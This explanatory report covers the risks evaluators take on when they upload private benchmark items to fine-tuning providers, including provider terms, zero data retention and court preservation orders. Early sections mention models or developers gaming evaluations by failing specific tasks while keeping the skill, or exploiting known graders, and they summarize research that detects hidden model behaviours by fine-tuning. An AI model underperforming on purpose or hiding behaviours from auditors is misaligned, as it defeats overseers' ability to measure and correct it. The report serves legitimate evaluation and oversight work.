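# Confidentiality and contamination risks of sending evaluation data to fine-tuning providers

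## What does an evaluator hand over when it fine-tunes a model through a commercial service?

A large language model produces text by computing with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a company sets by training the model on a great deal of writing. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do. Some evaluations resemble school exams, while others test whether the model could help someone write malicious software or grow a dangerous virus. The company that trained the model, called the developer, runs many such tests itself. An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that measures what the model can do, such as a government institute or a non-profit research group.

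The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders exchange text with the model through an application programming interface (API). Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, the provider (the company running the service) trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then queries that copy. The provider may be the developer, a cloud company such as Microsoft, or a host of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An evaluator that fine-tunes a closed model this way can get a better measurement, but it has to give the provider material it would rather keep confidential.

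### Why evaluators fine-tune

A model can fail a test that it is able to pass. It may refuse on ethical grounds, submit an answer without checking it, or stop to wait for an approval that will not come. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls such failures spurious, meaning that they have little to do with underlying ability and that a small amount of training or better tools can remove them. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the same purpose.

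METR also has more specific reasons. A thief or a rogue employee could fine-tune the model, so a test of the original version would miss what that person could get it to do. If the developer releases the model widely, its users will collectively try many ways of prompting it. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant skill, which is harder to do if the evaluator does some training of its own. METR based this advice on experience with evaluations, had not confirmed it by experiment, and called it "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

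Regulation now also encourages fine-tuning in evaluations, at least by developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as an example.

Auditors can also use fine-tuning to look for hidden behaviour rather than hidden ability. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small fraction of the parameters of several open-weight models on 200 to 450 examples of a bad behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour in some hard-to-find context learned it faster than models that did not, even where ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to tell a pair of models apart. The researchers suggest that providers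 could modify commercial fine-tuning APIs to allow such audits of closed models. The auditor would then be giving the provider examples of the exact behaviour it was looking for.

### Two kinds of training, two kinds of upload

The evaluator uploads a collection of items, called the elicitation set, to fine-tune the model. It then scores the tuned model on a collection called the test set. The fine-tuning method determines what each item in the elicitation set must contain.

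Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate correct responses, so the evaluator must supply one with every prompt. The file can be small, since OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that imitation won't show the most a model can do, because the model may do better with strategies no human would use than by copying human demonstrations, and because this kind of training may need more examples than the evaluator has.

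For reinforcement fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies prompts and a grader, a rule that gives each response a numerical score, instead of example responses for the model to imitate. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several responses to each prompt, grades them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method fails if the model never succeeds at the task, because there are no successes to reinforce.

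A grader can reveal as much as an answer key. The simplest type listed in OpenAI's *Graders* compares the response with a reference answer, which the evaluator uploads in the data file as an extra field on the same line as the prompt. Another type sends the response to a second model with written marking instructions. A third is Python code, up to 256 kilobytes, which the service runs on its own machines. In the example in OpenAI's reinforcement guide, the marking instructions contain a fictional company's entire security policy, followed by sample answers with the mark each deserves. An evaluator's rubric would go in the same place. Some graders, such as code that checks whether a proposed solution satisfies an equation, need no stored answer, but they still reveal what the evaluator counts as success.

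### The steps of a job and the copies they leave

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, but its guides still give a detailed picture of how such a job runs.

1. The evaluator uploads a training file with one example per line. The provider now holds the elicitation set, answers included, as a stored file with its own identifier.
2. Automated screening checks the file for harmful content. At OpenAI this starts when the customer launches a reinforcement job, not when the file arrives, and it covers the test file as well as the training file. Microsoft screens training data during import and fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. The customer gets back the categories of harm, and by then the provider has received the data.
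3. The service trains the model in several passes over the file, called epochs. The job in OpenAI's supervised example makes ten. Training leaves a set of altered weights and a file of results.
4. During training, the service measures progress on a separate validation file. This is optional in supervised jobs; for reinforcement jobs both OpenAI and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* require one. At each validation step OpenAI's service combines the prompts, the model's responses and the grader's output into a new stored record, so a job with eight validation steps leaves eight such records.
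5. The service saves checkpoints, which are complete, usable versions of the model from partway through training. OpenAI keeps those from the last three epochs of a supervised job, and the three with the highest validation scores in a reinforcement job.
6. The provider tests the tuned model for harmful behaviour before the customer may use it. OpenAI's reinforcement guide names instructions for illicit acts among the categories, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often. An evaluator of dangerous abilities can therefore hand over its data and get no model in return.
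7. The evaluator sends its test prompts to the tuned model and collects the replies. Both pass through the provider's systems, and any log that the provider keeps will contain them.

The altered weights belong in this inventory because they can retain training items. OpenAI recommends checkpoints for cases where a model improves early on and then overfits, meaning it "memorizes the dataset instead of learning generalizable knowledge". This practical warning doesn't measure how many items a tuned model could recite, but it does show that the tuned model and each checkpoint may be partial and imperfect copies of the training file.

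Through a commercial service, the evaluator gets only metrics, the model's replies and the name of a model to call. It can still compare the model before and after fine-tuning, without seeing the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by depth of access and places such comparisons well beyond "black-box" testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

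### Exposing questions and exposing answers

An evaluator gives up some privacy even in ordinary testing through an API. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer who hosts the API could in principle observe everything the evaluator does, and that the evaluator has little assurance beyond the developer's word that its activity isn't being logged. Some developers offer certain customers zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep content after answering. Because of the risk of logging, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, made a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models. OpenAI's o3 model was tested on that set, while the fully private set was kept off commercial APIs.

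An evaluator that only queries a model sends the questions and marks the replies itself. Fine-tuning requires it to send the answers or the grader as well. Someone who obtained only the questions would have to solve them before training a model to do well on them, and for hard expert questions that is most of the work. A training file supplies those answers in a format made for training. If the grader leaked, a developer who knew how the evaluator awards marks could raise a model's score without improving the underlying ability. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker knew the official test's parameters well enough to write software that recognised it.

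Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with two sets. $P_E$ is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and $R_M$ is the information that the model's owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem whenever $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty. They think that in ordinary testing the owner may have no explicit need to see the test items, only an indirect interest in them because it wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds. A standard fine-tuning service, however, needs the examples in order to train on them, so the elicitation set falls into $P_E \cap R_M$ as soon as the evaluator orders the job.

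A provider that receives only the test questions can still end up with many of the answers if it keeps the tuned model's replies. If the model gets 120 of 200 questions right, the replies contain 120 correct answers, but the provider lacks the answer key that separates them from the 80 wrong ones.

### An example with 600 items

An evaluator might own a private benchmark of 600 test items, which it keeps unpublished so that nobody can train a model on them. It randomly assigns the items to three groups of 200, so that the groups are alike on average and can be meaningfully compared later. It fine-tunes a model on the first group and tests the fine-tuned model on the second. The third group is the withheld set, which no provider has ever received.

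| Group | Items | What the evaluator sends | What the provider holds when the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation set | 200 | Prompts with answers | The uploaded file, validation records if any, and weights and checkpoints trained on the items |
| Test set | 200 | Prompts only | Prompts and the model's replies, if the service logs them; no answer key |
| Withheld set | 200 | Nothing | Nothing |

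The provider has seen 400 questions and 200 answers. Testing the untuned model on the same 200 prompts, which the evaluator must do to learn what tuning added, adds replies to the provider's systems but no new questions. A reinforcement job also needs a validation file. If the evaluator uses the 200 test items and uploads their reference answers, the number of exposed answers doubles to 400. The evaluator can avoid this by setting aside 40 of the elicitation items for validation, which leaves 160 for training.

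### Four different harms

A test is disclosed when people who should not know its contents can learn them. This matters even if no model trains on the items, because a developer that knows what an evaluator measures can prepare for it.

Some test material could help someone cause serious harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cyber attack. Leaking this hazardous task data endangers the public more than it damages the measurement, because the evaluator can replace the test but cannot take back a dangerous protocol once it is disclosed. Fine-tuning carries more of this risk than ordinary testing because the evaluator hands over experts' worked answers as well as the questions, and the answers may reveal much more about a dangerous procedure.

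Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The evaluator knowingly trains the tuned copy on the elicitation set, so the concern is contamination of later models, whose scores other people will read as evidence of general ability. Disclosure contaminates those models only if a person or an automatic process then moves the items from the provider's customer storage into a training set.

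The remaining harm can occur even if the provider does nothing wrong. An evaluator can spoil its own result by tuning the model on items too similar to the test items. METR's guidelines rule out training on solutions to the test tasks, and a random split of one pool complies with that rule but may still defeat its purpose. If the 600 items include 60 pairs of near-duplicates (the same problem with different numbers), about 40 of those 120 items will land in the test set. Each has roughly a one-in-three chance that its twin is in the elicitation set, so the model will have trained on the twins of around 13 test questions, with their answers. If it would otherwise have got 40 percent of those questions right and now gets them all right, its score rises by about four percentage points that do not reflect elicited ability.

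METR treats a much higher score on the elicitation items than on the test items as a sign of overfitting. Because overfitting can also lower the test score, it suggests also trying a version fitted less closely to the elicitation items. Near-duplicates across the two groups make overfitting harder to detect, because they raise the test score and so narrow the gap. It is safer to look for them before randomly assigning items to groups, and to keep each cluster of near-duplicates in one group. An evaluator can also take its elicitation items from elsewhere. In a companion protocol, METR (2024) names the public part of its own task suite as a good place to start, and tuning on public items also means uploading fewer private answers.

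## What do providers promise about keeping, deleting and reusing uploaded data?

An evaluator that uploads private items relies on the provider's terms to protect them. OpenAI, Microsoft and two hosts of open-weight models, Thinking Machines Lab and Together AI, all promise that by default they won't train their general models on a customer's fine-tuning data. They differ more on how long they keep the data, how strictly they must keep it confidential, and whether the evaluator can download the tuned model.

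### The terms side by side

OpenAI states in its guide to data controls that since 1 March 2023 it has not trained on data sent to its API unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Data usage policies* (2023) presented this rule as a change, so evaluators can't rely on it for items they sent before that date. An uploaded training file stays in storage until the customer deletes it or it expires at a time the customer set.

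Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, among others, through a cloud platform called Foundry. It promises that customers' training data is not available to other customers or to OpenAI, and won't be used to train any general-purpose model without the customer's permission or instruction.

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, promises in its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) not to use, copy or share customers' datasets to develop or improve its technologies, for example by training models. Together AI's privacy policy rules out training without explicit consent.

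Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are cloud platforms that host Anthropic's Claude models. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, fine-tuning materials count as customer content, but Anthropic takes no responsibility for the cloud platforms. The customer's agreement with Amazon or Google governs how long a file stays there and what the cloud company may do with it. An agreement with Google also governs these matters for an evaluator that tunes a Gemini model on Google's cloud.

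| Service and date of terms | Does it train general models on uploads? | How long does it keep them? | Who deletes them? | Are they contractually confidential? | Can the customer download the tuned weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 23 November 2026 | Only if the customer opts in | Until deleted | The customer; also OpenAI after the contract ends, with exceptions (agreement of 1 May 2025) | Yes (agreement of 1 May 2025) | No; the customer calls the model through the API |
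| Microsoft Foundry, 1 May 2026 | Only with the customer's permission or instruction | No fixed limit | The customer, at any time | Not addressed, beyond the promise that other customers and model developers get no access | Not addressed |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker), 10 January 2026 | No | As long as the service or the law requires | The company, on written request, except for ordinary backups | Yes, for confidential datasets | Yes, for open models that the company lists |
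| Together AI, privacy policy of 17 December 2025 | Only if the customer opts in | As long as the policy's purposes require | The customer, in the settings | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Claude models on Bedrock or Vertex AI, Anthropic, undated | Anthropic gets no access; otherwise the cloud contract decides | Cloud contract decides | Cloud contract decides | Cloud contract decides | Cloud contract decides |

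The last column matters because an evaluator that can download the tuned weights can test the model on its own machines. In the example with 600 items, it could run the 200 test questions there, and the provider would see only the 200 elicitation items. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't allow such downloads for its own models unless it agrees in writing.

### How far confidentiality and deletion reach

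OpenAI promises in the May 2025 version of its services agreement to use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Customer content counts as confidential information, which OpenAI may share only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it and are bound by similar confidentiality duties.

OpenAI's agreement defines customer content as "the Input and the Output" and does not name training files. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the agreement where the two conflict, mention "the Input or fine-tuning files" as if they were different things, though this is probably loose drafting. The agreement also protects anything the customer identifies as confidential when handing it over, so an evaluator can make sure its elicitation set is covered by marking it confidential at that point. Thinking Machines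 Lab and Anthropic expressly count uploaded datasets as customer content.

Thinking Machines Lab must keep confidential information secret for five years after the contract ends, and trade secrets indefinitely. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its agreement lists the duty to delete among the clauses that continue after termination but omits the section on confidentiality. OpenAI could argue that its duty of secrecy therefore ends with the contract, and a customer could answer that termination does not affect obligations that had already accrued.

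This matters because OpenAI can keep some customer content after the contract ends. It must delete all customer content within 30 days of termination, except content that the law requires it to retain and "Abusive Customer Content", meaning inputs or outputs that break its rules of use. A test of whether a model will help with a cyber attack could produce many such inputs and outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab also limits what it promises to delete. On written request, it will return or destroy confidential material and certify the destruction in writing, but electronic copies from normal network backups are exempt, so a copy could survive even when the certificate is accurate. When the contract ends, the customer normally has 30 days to export its data. After that, the company may delete the data but doesn't have to, so an evaluator who wants it deleted still needs to ask.

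Deleting the training file doesn't delete the tuned model or its checkpoints, which may have memorized some of the items. Microsoft and Together AI let customers delete both, as separate steps. OpenAI says it doesn't share a customer's tuned model or use it to train others, according to a reply that quotes the company in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?* OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the remaining customers of its fine-tuning service will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, but gives no date for removing old training files. Evaluators that used the service should delete those files themselves.

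If a provider breaks its promise, the evaluator may recover very little. Customers of OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab keep ownership of the data they upload, but owning a test doesn't make it private again after a leak. OpenAI's agreement limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If an evaluator had paid \$3,000 in that period and an ordinary mistake exposed a benchmark that cost \$300,000 to write, it could recover at most \$3,000. It could also ask for an order to stop further disclosure, but that helps only if the items haven't already spread.

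Protection is weaker still for beta or preview versions of a service. OpenAI gives no warranty that content in them will be secure. Anthropic limits its liability for them to \$1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. Microsoft warns that preview features may not meet all its storage conditions, which include encryption and the customer's ability to delete data at any time. Evaluators may often encounter these terms because new models and training methods tend to be released as previews.

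### Separating the provider from the developer

The developer has the most to gain from seeing an evaluator's questions, because its own model is being tested. If the evaluator tunes the model through a third-party cloud, the developer does not have to receive the questions. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and says the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Anthropic likewise says that the technology it supplies to Bedrock and Vertex AI gives it no access to a customer's instance or the content there.

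With this separation, the developer can't study the test to prepare for it, or add the items to its next training set, unless the cloud company passes them on. The evaluator still has to trust the cloud company, which now holds the file instead of the developer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also train their own models, and they earn money from the developers' models they host. Gemini has no such separation on Google's cloud, because Google is both developer and provider.

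Open-weight models offer the same benefit when a company other than the developer hosts them, because the developer plays no part in the tuning job. Thinking Machines Lab also promises not to share customer content with third parties for use in developing those parties' technologies.

Sometimes a model can be fine-tuned only through a third-party cloud. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the sole provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older OpenAI models.

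### Opt-ins, usage data, regions and new terms

A customer can waive the promise not to train on its data by changing one setting. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organization can choose to share its evaluation and fine-tuning data, which OpenAI uses to measure model quality and to "inform future evaluation and training of models". The setting is off by default, and only an account owner can turn it on, for all projects or selected ones.

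As of September 2026, in return for sharing data, OpenAI processed up to seven shared evaluation runs a week free of charge and charged customers less for queries to models they had tuned by reinforcement on shared data. An account owner trying to save money could therefore release an elicitation set for training, including the answers, without anyone breaking the contract. Another setting shares ordinary prompts and replies, which would also release the 200 test questions. OpenAI tells customers not to share confidential material and lets them opt out at any time, but it does not promise to withdraw what they have already shared. Anthropic's comparable setting, Development Partner Mode, allows it to train on whatever the customer submits.

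Providers also collect information about a job that they don't count as customer content. Thinking Machines Lab calls this "usage data" and claims ownership of it. The company may use it for any lawful purpose, including developing new products, but may share it with third parties only in de-identified or aggregated form. OpenAI's "system data" covers account details, metadata and usage statistics. Neither category contains the test items, but the size and timing of jobs could show that an evaluator is preparing a particular kind of test.

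OpenAI's list of system data also includes the more revealing "structured output schema", a template in which the customer specifies the fields that a model's answer must have. If an evaluator named those fields after the stages of making a toxin, the template alone would show what the test measures. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the fields neutral names.

Choosing a storage region does not always keep data inside it. As of November 2026, OpenAI offered local storage but not local processing in Britain, Canada, Japan and several other countries. It may process content from customers using those regions elsewhere and store it there temporarily. With Microsoft's "Global" deployments, stored data stays in the customer's chosen geography, but prompts and replies may travel to any geography where the model runs. Thinking Machines Lab relies partly on other companies' infrastructure, including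 for storage, and disclaims responsibility for those companies' acts as far as the law allows. If a government institute uploads hazardous task data, even a temporary copy in another country may break its security rules.

The terms can also change while a file is in storage. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it judges to materially affect customers' rights, unless the law requires faster action. Other changes take effect when OpenAI posts them, and continued use counts as acceptance. Most changes do not apply to an order form the customer has already signed with OpenAI, which gives an evaluator a reason to negotiate one. Together AI's changes take effect on posting, and the company may transfer customers' data as part of a merger or sale. Deleting the file as soon as the job is done limits what later terms can affect.

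### The New York Times preservation order

A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted it to stop destroying logs that might support their case. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

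In January, the judge refused a request that OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the logs of users who had requested deletion. By May, OpenAI still had not told her whether it had taken steps to preserve and separate those logs, or would do so without an order.

The next day OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments". She declined. On 26 June district judge Sidney Stein also left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

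The order covered ordinary API customers as well as ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the affected groups as users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. The exempt groups it lists are ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, and API endpoints under zero data retention, where OpenAI had no stored content to preserve.

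The order covered output logs, so if an evaluator tested a model through the ordinary API in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept the model's replies beyond the usual 30 days. The order did not mention uploaded training files, so its wording did not prevent OpenAI from deleting an elicitation set uploaded for fine-tuning if the evaluator asked.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI keeps the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also continues to preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of named websites. OpenAI could therefore still be storing an American evaluator's replies from that summer after its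 duty to keep a British evaluator's had ended.

OpenAI stated in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. It also said the order did not change its default rule against training on business data. By OpenAI's account, then, the order meant that evaluators' data was kept longer but was no more likely to be used for training.

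A court can still order a provider to give stored logs to the other side in a lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reported that Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, which the publishers wanted for expert analysis, and that OpenAI asked her to reconsider. That dispute concerned ChatGPT conversations, not fine-tuning files.

The software developer Simon Willison suggested that paying API customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not cover. Moving would have avoided this order, but a court could issue a similar one against another company. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both reserve the right to disclose confidential information when the law requires it, and both promise to try to warn the customer first where they can.

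### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator can check its settings and confirm that the provider has received its instructions. The account owner can see whether data sharing is off. According to OpenAI's *Files*, the service returns a true-or-false "deleted" value when a customer deletes a file. The customer can then list its remaining files. A Microsoft customer with approval to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can check that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in its resource's settings. All these signals come from the provider's own software, and none rules out a surviving backup or second copy.

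Outside audits add some assurance. OpenAI (2026) reports that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, a standard independent examination of a company's security and confidentiality controls, and its services agreement entitles a customer to the latest audit report once a year. Such an audit can establish that sensible controls exist, but it doesn't check whether one customer's 200 questions are in a training set.

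OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* lets a customer arrange an audit or inspection at the customer's expense, but only to the extent that data protection law requires. That law covers personal data, which benchmark questions rarely contain, so an evaluator may be unable to use this right for its test items.

The evaluator therefore has to trust that nobody copied its file into a training set, that the file was deleted from every system, and that a cloud company did not share it with the developer. The evaluator could try to negotiate stronger inspection rights, but the standard rights to receive audit reports and have data deleted do not let it search a later model's training data.

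## Does zero data retention cover fine-tuning?

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR), which is available only to customers it approves, does not cover fine-tuning. As of November 2026, OpenAI's data-controls documentation lists the parts of its API that receive uploaded files and run fine-tuning jobs as not eligible. An evaluator with ZDR can probably query a tuned model without OpenAI storing the test questions, but OpenAI still stores the elicitation set, including the answers.

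In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain "prompts or model responses" after it has processed a request. As worded, this promise does not cover training files, which are neither prompts nor model responses.

### Abuse-monitoring logs and application state

OpenAI stores API customers' data for two purposes. One is to catch customers who break its rules, for which it keeps abuse-monitoring logs. The logs may contain prompts, replies and information derived from them, such as an automatic classifier's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful. By default, OpenAI creates logs for every use of the API and keeps them for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

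Application state is data that a feature stores to do its job. It includes uploaded training files and the data that a fine-tuning job leaves behind. OpenAI normally keeps both until the customer deletes them.

Customers can apply for either of two settings that reduce this storage. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the logs on every endpoint, with rare exceptions for images and files sent as part of a prompt. It doesn't affect application state. ZDR has the same effect on the logs and also stops the main query endpoints from storing exchanges, even if the customer's software turns storage on. ZDR doesn't stop ineligible endpoints from storing application state.

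Both settings therefore remove the logged copy of an elicitation set but leave the file in storage. Their effects on the test set can differ, depending on which endpoint the evaluator uses.

| Endpoint | What an evaluator would use it for | Default log retention | Application state | Eligible for ZDR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Uploading the elicitation set | Up to 30 days | Until deleted or expired | No |
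| Fine-tuning jobs | Training the model | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Evals | Scoring a model with OpenAI's evaluation tool | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Batches | Sending test prompts in bulk | Up to 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Chat completions | Querying a model | Up to 30 days | None by default, apart from temporary caching | Yes |
| Responses | Querying a model | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days by default | Yes |

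An evaluator that already has ZDR may not realize that the evals and batches endpoints still store data. If it sends its test prompts in bulk, or uploads them with the reference answers to OpenAI's evaluation tool, OpenAI keeps them, as it does the training file. The evaluator can avoid this by sending the prompts through a ZDR-eligible query endpoint and grading the replies on its own machines.

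### Why a tuning job needs storage

OpenAI's documentation gives no reason for excluding fine-tuning, but the way fine-tuning works explains most of the exclusion. To answer a prompt, the service needs to hold it only while the model generates the answer. A tuning job can run for hours and reads the whole training file once per epoch, so the service must hold the file at least until training ends. If a machine fails halfway through, the service needs the file again to resume.

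A provider doesn't need to keep the training file after the fine-tuning job finishes. It could delete the file automatically, and a customer who wanted to run a second job could upload it again. Keeping the file until the customer deletes it is a convenience, and OpenAI could offer evaluators a stricter default.

The tuned model is harder to reconcile with zero retention. The customer is paying for lasting changes to the model's weights, so even a service that deleted every training file when the job finished would still store something derived from the data, which may contain fragments of it.

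### The 600 items under each setting

Suppose the evaluator with 600 items uploads its elicitation set of 200 on 1 March and runs a supervised fine-tuning job. On 3 March it sends the 200 test questions to both the untuned and the tuned model through the chat completions endpoint, for a total of 400 exchanges. It deletes the training file on 4 March. The table gives the normal storage periods, leaving aside legal orders and investigations.

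| Setting | 200 elicitation items, with answers | 200 test questions, with the models' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Default | In file storage until 4 March; any content in the logs until about 31 March | In the logs until about 2 April |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | In file storage until 4 March | Not in the logs or in lasting storage |
| ZDR | In file storage until 4 March | Not in the logs or in lasting storage |

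Either special setting cuts the exposure of an evaluator's elicitation set from about 30 days to three, but only if the evaluator deletes the file. Otherwise, the file stays indefinitely under any setting.

The choice of setting matters more if the evaluator uses the responses endpoint instead. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI would store the 400 exchanges as application state for at least 30 days unless the evaluator turned storage off in each request. Under ZDR, OpenAI turns storage off automatically.

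ZDR still allows some short-lived storage. The service may cache the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a prompt, so that it can reuse them for other prompts that begin with the same text. It encrypts these numbers and keeps them for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. A test whose questions all begin with the same long instructions would benefit from this cache. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's setting, but few capability tests contain images.

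It is less certain that ZDR covers queries to a tuned model. Both query endpoints are eligible, and OpenAI's published exceptions for them involve features such as audio, caching and outside tools, not tuned models. ZDR therefore probably applies to tuned models as it does to other models on those endpoints, but OpenAI doesn't state this. An evaluator with an expensive test set could ask for written confirmation before sending it.

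An organization approved for zero data retention (ZDR) should also check which project its requests belong to, because it can override its organization-wide setting for individual projects, including by selecting "None". If a colleague created the evaluation project with "None" selected, OpenAI would log the test questions even though the organization has ZDR.

A training file is also more exposed to court orders than a ZDR query is. If an order like the one in the New York Times case covered uploaded files, an evaluator's ZDR approval would not protect a training file still in storage.

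### Deletion, expiry and encryption keys

Since ZDR doesn't cover the file, an evaluator has to limit the exposure in other ways. It can delete the file by hand, and it can also set an expiry time with the "expires_after" parameter so that the service deletes the file if nobody remembers to. An evaluator that expects a job to take six hours might choose an expiry of two days, which leaves time to rerun a failed job.

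Both methods shorten the storage period but don't eliminate it. While the file exists, OpenAI's systems can read it, and under the default settings, deleting it doesn't clear the separate abuse-monitoring logs. To minimize exposure, an evaluator needs to delete the file early and have Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR for the logs.

OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management lets customers encrypt the application state they create with a key they control and keep in their own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Fine-tuning on images returns an error when this feature is on, but OpenAI lists no such limit for fine-tuning on text.

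If someone copies the encrypted file from storage, they can't read it without the customer-held key. The customer could also withdraw the key to make any remaining copies unreadable. But the service has to decrypt the file to train on it, so the key doesn't hide the 200 answers from the systems running the job. Secure enclaves address that problem by keeping data encrypted during processing too.

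### What OpenAI added in 2026

ZDR makes misuse harder to detect. Safety systems that work under it check each interaction separately, and OpenAI argued in August 2026 that some serious threats can be seen only across several interactions. A malicious user might probe a model's safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts, or disguise an attack as routine research. An evaluator that sends 200 questions about cyber attacks could look much the same to an automated monitor.

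OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is an automated system that looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the text to the company's staff. When it finds a risk, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the underlying text to appeal or to explain legitimate work.

OpenAI's documentation now describes three arrangements that build on this system or limit ZDR in other ways:

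- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing.** The content stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated system analyses it for signs of misuse. The customer has to set up this storage and meet further technical requirements.
- **Private Retention.** OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It then keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff may not review that content unless the law requires it.
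- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can also withdraw those protections where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", again after written notice. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and people may read it. Retention of other content doesn't change.

Safety Retention is the arrangement most likely to expose a test of dangerous abilities, because a classifier would flag the questions that the evaluator most wants to keep private. For example, OpenAI might keep 150 of 200 questions on cyberattacks, but not the 50 most harmless. Private Retention could cover a wider range of content, since OpenAI may keep a sample of ordinary requests as well as flagged ones, but it protects that content much better from human readers.

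The strength of that protection depends partly on who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI announced that it was developing an option in which it would store the content but only the customer would hold the keys, so OpenAI's staff could not read it. The documentation for Private Retention describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys, and refers customers to a technical white paper for details. Evaluators should ask who holds them, because if OpenAI does, the ban on human review is a company rule rather than a technical barrier.

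Even under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can learn something about an evaluation without seeing its questions. If a government institute's account produced a run of severe alerts in a category such as biological weapons, OpenAI could infer what the institute was testing and roughly when.

The system is also new. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that OpenAI began to roll out Private Safety Processing in September, but that only a small group of companies could use it in late November. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and related techniques can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such designs. Updates matter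 to an evaluator because a system that returns only a category and a severity today could return more after its code changes.

None of these arrangements protects an elicitation set. OpenAI lists its file and fine-tuning endpoints as ineligible for Private Retention and Safety Retention too, and its existing endpoint limits still apply to ZDR with Private Safety Processing. The new arrangements matter for the test questions, and for evaluators that test the newest models without fine-tuning them.

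Those evaluators can't assume that every developer will offer ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. iXBT reported that by late November Anthropic had opened a beta of a monitoring system that lets companies keep their own data.

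### Microsoft's equivalent

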